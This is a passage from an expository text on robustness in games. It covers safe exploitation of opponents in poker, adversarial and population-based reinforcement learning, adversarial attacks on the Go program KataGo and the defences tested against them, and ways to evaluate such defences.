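Here V(π, b) is the policy's reward against the opponent's move b, averaged over the moves the policy might draw. The account never falls below 0, because the learner never risks more than it contains. After T rounds, the balance equals the learner's total expected reward minus T times v*. So over any number of rounds, the learner's expected reward per round is at least the minimax value v* on average, even if its model of the opponent is completely wrong.

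Using average rewards matters because actual winnings include luck. Suppose a learner in rock, paper, scissors plays the first round at random and, if it wins a point, risks that point in the second by acting on a prediction of its opponent's move. It wins the first round a third of the time, and an opponent that has taught it a false model then takes the point back. It loses the first round a third of the time too, but the opponent has no reason to return that point. Over the two rounds, the learner loses an average of 1/3 of a point in total, whereas random play would average 0.

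In plain rock, paper, scissors, the account k always stays at 0. When k = 0, the learner has to play each move with equal probability, and every move by the opponent then averages exactly 0. The learner therefore can't safely exploit even an opponent that always plays rock.

Now give the opponent a fourth move, "blank", which loses to everything. This move is dominated because choosing randomly among rock, paper and scissors does better on average against any move. The minimax value is still 0, but an opponent that plays blank gives the learner a point even when the learner plays randomly. Ganzfried and Sandholm call such mistakes gifts. In the following example, the learner expects rock.

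| Round | Learner | Opponent | Learner's average reward | Account afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | random | rock | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | random | blank | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | paper | rock | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | paper | scissors | −1 | 1 |
| 5 | paper | scissors | −1 | 0 |
| 6 | random | scissors | 0 | 0 |

One gift let the learner play paper in round 3. If the opponent had kept playing rock, the account would have grown by a point per round, and the learner could have exploited the opponent indefinitely. The opponent switched to scissors, but won back only the two points it had lost. Even an opponent that played blank deliberately as bait couldn't gain overall.

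In poker, an opponent can make gifts in many ways, such as folding the best possible hand. But a learner that doesn't see the opponent's cards can't always tell whether a fold was a mistake. To stay safe, it can count only the smallest gift consistent with what it saw.

The method also requires the learner to know the minimax value and a policy that secures it. Jeary and Turrini point out that this is realistic only in small games. In no-limit Texas hold'em, even the best programs only approximate an equilibrium, so Jeary and Turrini redefine the value a safe learner must secure.

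### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Li and Huang's learner combines the detection method described above with restricted responses. It changes its model only where it has confirmed a deviation, and uses the smallest deviation consistent with the data. It then computes restricted responses for several values of p and calculates how much each could lose to a perfect opponent. It uses a response only if this loss is within a fixed budget (0.15 chips per hand in Leduc poker).

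They tested the learner on 24 fixed opponents. Half made one or two serious mistakes, and the others made many slight ones.

| Method | Average gain (chips per hand) | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to the true strategy | 1.169 | 6.11 |
| Half best response to the model, half equilibrium | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Restricted response with p fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 |
| Li and Huang's learner | 0.209 | 0.150 |

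The gains are for the last fifth of each 800-hand match. The simple mixture earned slightly more than the restricted responses but exposed the learner to losses nearly 14 times the budget. Adjusting p during play earned little more than fixing it at 0.5. But the fixed value stayed within the budget only by chance, and in another test a fixed p of 0.7 exceeded the budget by 65%. All the realistic methods earned less than a fifth of the available gain, mainly because they had to identify the opponent first.

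Li and Huang also tested false teaching. An opponent first played with an obvious weakness and then, once the learner had begun to exploit it, switched to the best response to the learner's policy. The learner lost 0.009 chips per hand over the match, while a version with no budget lost 1.25. However, the budget is renewed every hand, so the guarantee allows a loss of up to 0.15 chips in each hand. Limiting the budget to the gifts already received from the opponent would have ruled out any expected loss.

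In a larger version of Leduc with five card ranks, the learner stayed within its safety budget but gained only 0.008 chips per hand. Li and Huang also tested it against three opponents that made a serious mistake in a rare situation. A best response would have won at least 1.3 chips per hand from each, but the learner won nothing because the situation came up too rarely in 800 hands for it to confirm the mistake.

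A learner can identify opponents faster if it has practised against similar ones. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained a neural network that reads all earlier hands against the current opponent. Its training opponents included strong players, earlier versions of itself and hand-made weak players. In Leduc poker it won about 1.0 big blinds per hand from the weak players, versus 0.5 for a similar network trained only against strong players and without access to earlier hands. It had a similar advantage against weak players it had not met in training. But the hand-made players never adapt, so these results don't show how the network would do against an opponent that pretends to be weak. *StratFormer* (2026), which also learns to model opponents, uses Leduc too, because researchers can compute exact best responses and exploitability there.

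*Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) addresses larger games, in which a program can search only a few moves ahead and must estimate the value of the positions it reaches. If these estimates assume good play, the program misses any mistake the opponent makes later. In battleship, for example, an opponent might always shoot at the top-left corner last. Placing a ship there wins every time, but a program that looks only a few moves ahead won't discover this. The paper's method uses a model of the opponent's strategy to evaluate later positions. In poker and battleship, it earned more than twice as much against opponents whose mistakes came beyond the search limit.

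Limits on a learner's losses are harder to guarantee in large games. Li and Huang's safety check takes about 3 milliseconds in Leduc poker because the computer can go through every possible hand. Limit Texas hold'em has about 9 × 10^17 states, so Johanson and colleagues had to compute their responses in a simplified game with about 6 billion states. They caution that a response's possible losses may differ between the simplified game and the full one.

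## Does training against attackers make an agent robust?

In most large games, nobody can calculate how much a policy could lose to its worst-case opponent. A designer can still train an adversary to find the policy's weaknesses, train the policy against that adversary, and repeat. This works well against the adversaries used in training, but protecting the policy against new ones is much harder. In the most thorough test so far, on the Go program KataGo, new adversaries could still beat every defended version.

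### Taking turns with one adversary

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots alongside an adversary that pushes them. They wanted policies that still work when the robot's mass or the floor's friction differs from the simulator's, and they treated such differences as unexpected forces. The adversary can push only at points the researchers chose, such as the foot of a one-legged hopper, and only up to a set strength. Its pushes in effect change the transition rules, and the limit on their strength corresponds to the uncertainty set in a robust Markov decision process.

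The method, known as RARL, has four steps:

1. Give both networks random weights.
2. Freeze the adversary and train the learner for a number of updates to raise its reward.
3. Freeze the learner and train the adversary for a number of updates to lower that same reward.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

The adversary has to keep learning, because the learner could otherwise tailor its policy to one fixed pattern of pushes.

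Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies for each of five tasks. On the four harder tasks, RARL had a higher average reward than ordinary training even when nothing pushed the robot. The gap between the two methods' best policies was smaller. RARL's best policy scored 5,444 against 5,093 for ordinary training on a two-legged runner and 5,854 against 5,418 on a walker, but slightly lower than ordinary training's best on the hopper and a swimmer. RARL policies also performed better under changed mass and friction, and against a new adversary trained to attack the finished policy.

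The adversary's strength is hard to set. Pinto and colleagues warn that very large forces make learning unstable, and an adversary that can always knock the robot over leaves it nothing to learn. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) adds that the adversary can learn faster than the learner, which has the same effect. Later methods impose stability conditions from control theory, which need extra tuning, or let the adversary alter only the robot's own actions.

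If the two policies reached a Nash equilibrium, the learner would have a worst-case guarantee against every force within the adversary's limits. But taking turns needn't lead there. In matching pennies, let x be the learner's probability of heads minus its probability of tails, and y the same for the adversary. The learner's expected reward is xy, the equilibrium is x = y = 0, and following the gradients gives

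x ← x + ηy

y ← y − ηx

If both players update simultaneously, x² + y² is multiplied by 1 + η² at every step, so they move away from the equilibrium until they reach the limits of the game. If they take turns with small steps, they circle it forever. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022) notes that most work on robust adversarial training uses such methods, known as gradient descent-ascent.

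### A population of adversaries

Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, point out a related problem with using a single adversary. They describe a robot that walks east while an adversary produces wind from the north or south. Suppose the rewards are:

| | Wind from the north | Wind from the south |
|---|---|---|
| **Lean north** | 10 | 0 |
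| **Lean south** | 0 | 10 |
| **Walk carefully** | 8 | 8 |

Walking carefully is the robust choice, but the robot may never learn it. While the wind comes from the north, leaning north earns the most reward. The adversary then switches to the south, the robot switches too, and the cycle repeats. Whenever training stops after the robot's turn, the trained robot falls over in wind from the other side. Adding random noise to the adversary's force at each step doesn't solve this, because the noise cancels out on average. Training needs to prepare the robot for a strong, steady wind from an unknown direction.

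Vinitsky and colleagues therefore train several adversaries, each starting from different random weights, and pick one at random for each episode. The learner trains on every episode, while each adversary trains only on the episodes it is picked for. If half the adversaries blow from the north and half from the south, leaning either way earns 5 on average, so the robot learns to walk carefully. If nine out of ten blow from the north, leaning north earns 9, so the robot leans north. But those nine can then do more harm by blowing from the south, and once enough of them switch, walking carefully again earns more than leaning.

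The learner would secure the minimax value if training reached a point where the learner was playing a best response to the population's average and every adversary was playing a best response to the learner. Such a point may not exist, because a small population with equal weights can't represent every mixture of attacks. Adding adversaries leaves each one with less training data. With ten, each learns from only a tenth of the episodes.

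In the robot experiments, new adversaries could easily exploit policies trained against a single adversary, but policies trained against a population were more robust. Training against a population also worked about as well as domain randomisation, in which a designer trains the robot on random values of quantities such as mass and friction. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) found a similar benefit in two simple competitive games. New attackers needed more training to exploit the victim, and larger populations gave more protection. This defence only delays attacks, but that can be enough if the extra training makes them impractical.

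### Policy-space response oracles and leagues

A population can also keep its old members, so that the learner doesn't forget how to beat them. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) introduced a general method for this, policy-space response oracles (PSRO). Each player starts with a set containing one random policy. The method then repeats these steps:

1. Simulate games between all combinations of policies in the sets, and record the average payoffs in a table.
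2. Choose a mixture of policies for each player from this table, for example its Nash equilibrium.
3. Use reinforcement learning to train a new policy for each player against the other players' mixture.
4. Add the new policies to the sets.

Suppose both players in rock, paper, scissors start with only rock in their sets of policies. Paper beats rock, so each player adds paper. The equilibrium between rock and paper is to play paper, so each player then adds scissors, which beats paper. The equilibrium is now to play each move a third of the time, and the process stops because no new policy can beat that. If each player instead trained only against the other's latest policy, the pair would go from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Training against the latest policy is a special case of PSRO in which the mixture puts all its weight on the newest policy.

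In a finite two-player zero-sum game, the process stops when neither player's best response improves on the current equilibrium mixture. If the best responses are exact, that mixture is an equilibrium of the whole game. The process must stop because there are only finitely many deterministic policies to add.

In practice, reinforcement learning finds only approximate best responses. If it misses a winning attack, the process can stop at a mixture that is still exploitable. The process may also run out of time long before it converges, as with the related double oracle method. The payoff table also grows quickly. With 50 policies per player, two players have 2,500 combinations to simulate and three have 125,000.

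League training assigns some members of the population to find weaknesses. As Vinitsky and colleagues describe it, the StarCraft program AlphaStar trained with a population of "exploiter" agents that were fine-tuned to beat it. An exploiter doesn't need to play well against anyone else, so it can look for odd strategies that self-play tends to miss. The league has the same limitation as PSRO, because it can only remove weaknesses that its exploiters find.

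These methods vary the opponent but keep the game the same. Samvelyan's MAESTRO also varies the environment. It keeps a population of opponents and, for each one, a collection of environments in which the learner does much worse than it could. The learner then practises on the combinations of opponent and environment where this gap is largest. MAESTRO chooses the two together because an opponent that is harmless in an open arena may be dangerous in a maze.

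### Three defences of KataGo

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences in Go, a game that should favour the defender because KataGo is far stronger than any human, an attacker can only make legal moves, and a perfect policy in a zero-sum game is also robust. The defences also had a clear target, the cyclic attack on loops of stones. The adversaries had the same grey-box access to KataGo as in the original attack.

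KataGo's developers began the first defence in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of self-play games from hand-written positions based on the attack. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By December 2023, KataGo no longer lost to the original adversary.

Tseng and colleagues then fine-tuned a cyclic adversary against the new network. They report in their introduction that this raised the adversary's win rate from 0% back up to 92%, using 8% as much compute as the defence, but they don't say there how much search KataGo used. In their detailed results, an adversary won 65% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, and its entire training took 13% as much compute as KataGo's. The new attack differed only slightly from the old one.

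They also found a new attack that needs no loop. The adversary sets up a position where KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. KataGo would normally capture one stone back, but the rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids it, and a group of the adversary's stones that looked dead survives. This "gift attack" won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, even though KataGo is already superhuman at 64 visits and had trained with the rule.

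In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from both attacks to the training data. By May, the cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift attack won none of 200 games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then fine-tuned an older cyclic adversary against the May network, and the adversary won 75% of games at 4,096 visits. The fine-tuning took 293 GPU-days (days of computing on one V100 graphics processor), or 0.7% of the compute used for KataGo.

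The second defence, iterated adversarial training, automates this contest. In each round, the victim played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. Once its results levelled off, the researchers froze the victim and fine-tuned the adversary to beat it. They did this nine times. The final victim resisted all the adversaries it had trained against, but the adversary fine-tuned against it afterwards won 59% of games at 4,096 visits.

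A harder test used an adversary that had never played any of the intermediate victims. It started from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet learned the cyclic attack, and it also learned to capture loops. It won 81% of games at 512 visits.

The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up a representation of the board by combining information from neighbouring points. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might evaluate the safety of a group by a local rule that fails for large loops. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program won two of three games against professionals, but a fine-tuned cyclic adversary beat it in 78% of games. Even the original adversary, which had not played this program before, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits.

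The table compares these results with the original attack. Compute is the adversary's total, including compute used for the earlier versions it started from, as a share of the victim's.

| Victim | Adversary | Victim's visits | Adversary's win rate | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, undefended | original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
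| KataGo, December 2023 | fine-tuned cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | fine-tuned cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | fine-tuned cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | fine-tuned cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | fine-tuned in the final round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | new cyclic | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| After nine rounds | new cyclic | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
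| Transformer | fine-tuned cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The transformer's 467% in the last column is weak evidence of how much compute an attack on a fully trained transformer would need, because this one was trained only briefly. The new adversary's 5% understates the attacker's compute relative to the defence, since three-quarters of the victim's compute went into ordinary KataGo training before the defence began. The adversary used 1,401 GPU-days, which is 21% of the 6,615 that the defence added.

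### What the defences improved

Each defence based on adversarial training worked against the attacks used in its training. With iterated adversarial training, victims quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the latest adversary at 256 visits, though they rarely reached 100%. They also stayed strong against earlier adversaries.

The defences also made new attacks harder when KataGo searched deeply. The original adversary won 72% of games against undefended KataGo even at 10 million visits. None of the new adversaries did as well against defended KataGo at 65,536 visits, and the new adversary in the nine-round test almost stopped winning at 4,096. A second new adversary's win rate also fell, from 91% at 512 visits to 5% at 4,096. So a defended program with plenty of time per move was considerably safer, although the 56% and 42% in the table show that it was still vulnerable.

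This protection also made KataGo somewhat weaker in ordinary play. The undefended version won 66% of its games against the version that had been through nine rounds of training, with both using 4,096 visits.

The reason the protection didn't extend further is less clear. Human players recognize the cyclic attacks as one trick, and an amateur can stop them by capturing the stones inside the loop in time, but KataGo's network seems to handle a different shape inside the loop almost as a new problem. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might still cover the whole family. Their experiment had only nine rounds because finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to stop them. The results show that nine closely related attacks are too few, but not whether hundreds of varied ones would be enough. Tseng and colleagues also propose trying PSRO, or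 letting the victim keep learning while under attack.

The newest KataGo network in the study dates from May 2024, and the researchers did not test the larger networks that KataGo began releasing that month. They mention one later defence, ResTNet, a hybrid of a convolutional network and a transformer that another group published in 2024. It plays better than a convolutional network of similar size, including on a set of cyclic positions, but is still vulnerable to them.

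### When the adversary is a teammate

In Go, anything that hurts KataGo helps its opponent, so a good adversary also has to be good at winning. Cooperative games break this link. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, show the problem with a small game much like this one, in which two players share a reward for choosing the same door:

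| | Partner takes door 1 | Partner takes door 2 | Partner blocks both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Learner takes door 1** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Learner takes door 2** | 0 | 1 | −1 |

If the partner aims only to lower the learner's reward, it blocks both doors. The learner then gets −1 whatever it does, so it learns nothing. Lauffer and colleagues call this self-sabotage, because the partner also ruins its own reward.

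Their remedy is to require the adversary to be rational, meaning that its policy must be a best response to at least one policy the learner might have. This rules out blocking both doors, which is never a best response, but allows taking door 2, which is a best response to a learner that also takes door 2. If the learner always takes door 1, the adversary can therefore take door 2, which exposes the learner's overreliance on one convention. The learner ends up choosing each door half the time, which earns 0.5 on average with any rational partner.

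Requiring the adversary to act rationally changes nothing in a zero-sum game, where hurting the learner is already rational. In games of mixed interests, a rational adversary can still make threats. In the game of chicken, for example, standing firm is a best response to a player who gives way, so a rational adversary may stand firm and force the learner to yield.

It is hard to impose this condition directly on a neural network. Rational policy gradient, the method that Lauffer and colleagues propose, gives the adversary a separate training partner called a manipulator. The adversary, with parameters θ, only ever tries to maximise its own reward U with the manipulator, whose parameters are m:

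θ' = θ + α ∇_θ U(θ, m)

The manipulator looks ahead to this update and changes its own behaviour so as to lower V, the reward the learner gets with the updated adversary:

m ← m − β ∇_m V(θ')

This is opponent shaping, the technique behind LOLA, used here to make training usefully harder. For example, the manipulator might always take door 2 so that the adversary learns to take it too. The designer discards the manipulator after training. The adversary also plays a small share of its training games with the learner itself, so that it doesn't fail just because the learner is unfamiliar.

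Lauffer and colleagues tried this in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare soup in a kitchen. A pair of agents trained by self-play scored 240. When a rational adversary replaced one of them, the score fell to 4.6, because the adversary walked around the kitchen anticlockwise and the remaining agent relied on its partner going clockwise. Walking anticlockwise is a good convention too, so the agent had a real weakness.

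A second experiment trained pairs of policies to score well with themselves and badly with each other, to find different ways of playing. Without the rationality condition, the policies scored 240 with themselves and 1.25 with each other, but only because they stood in front of the plates when paired with a different partner. An earlier method for preventing sabotage scored 220 and 2, for the same reason. With rational policy gradient, both scores were 240. This kitchen apparently allows few strategies that are truly incompatible, and rational policy gradient didn't use sabotage to make the policies seem incompatible.

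The researchers also tested robustness in a game where two players collect coloured coins and share a reward of 1 when they meet with the same colour. In this version, neither player could see the other's position. The researchers froze each learner and trained three kinds of adversary against it. The first could do anything, while the other two had to be rational. The second tried to lower the learner's reward, and the third tried to increase the learner's regret, the gap between its reward and what another agent could earn with the same partner.

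| Learner's training | Unrestricted adversary | Rational, lowers reward | Rational, increases regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rational adversarial training | 0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Rational training based on regret | 0 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Ordinary adversarial training hurt the learner, because the adversary sabotaged the game from the start and the learner never learned to play. Both rational methods in the table made the learner much more robust than self-play did. A third rational method, designed to find diverse strategies, did poorly here, scoring only 0.25 in the last test.

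The zeros in the first column occur because the unrestricted adversary collected no coins, and no learner can earn a reward with such a partner. Rational training prepares a learner for partners with different habits but does not protect it against one that tries to make the task fail. MARTA addresses that danger more directly by training agents with malfunctioning teammates, provided the rest of the team can still complete the task.

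Rational policy gradient is also slow to train. The version for diverse strategies takes roughly six times as long as self-play. The gradients through another agent's learning step are noisy, so training needs large batches. There is no proof that the method converges to rational policies, and the games tested so far are small.

### How to test a defence

A defended agent's results against its training adversaries are weak evidence of its robustness, as the nine-round version of KataGo shows. The basic test is to train a new adversary against the frozen agent, as Littman did with his football policies. The reward during adversarial training can't replace this test because, as Vinitsky and colleagues point out, a high reward may only mean that the adversary was weak, and a low reward may only mean that the learner was weak.

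Testing a defence against one new adversary isn't enough to show that it is robust. In the fifth, sixth and eighth rounds of KataGo's iterated training, the adversary did poorly against the newly trained victim, so the defence might have looked successful if testing had stopped there. The ninth adversary later beat all three of those victims. In the coin game, self-play looked robust against one kind of rational adversary (0.96) and fragile against another (0.16).

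The attack an adversary finds can also depend on where its training starts. Tseng and colleagues found the gift attack by starting from an early adversary that hadn't yet learned the cyclic attack, while adversaries trained from later versions kept finding new cyclic attacks. A flat learning curve doesn't prove that an attack has failed, because the original cyclic adversary improved little for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search.

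A useful report of such a test has to state how much compute the adversary used, what it could see of the victim, and how much search the victim had. The new adversary in the nine-round test won 81% or 4% of its games, depending on the victim's search. Tseng and colleagues propose measuring robustness by the least compute needed to train an adversary that wins a given share of games. An experiment can only give an upper limit on this number, because an untried attack that needs less compute may exist. The number also depends on the attacker's access, since an attacker that can copy the victim's weights wins half its games without any training by playing the copy against the victim.

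Tseng and colleagues also suggest a standard that doesn't depend on compute. An agent fails it by losing a game that a competent human could have stepped in and saved. Every version of KataGo they tested failed it.
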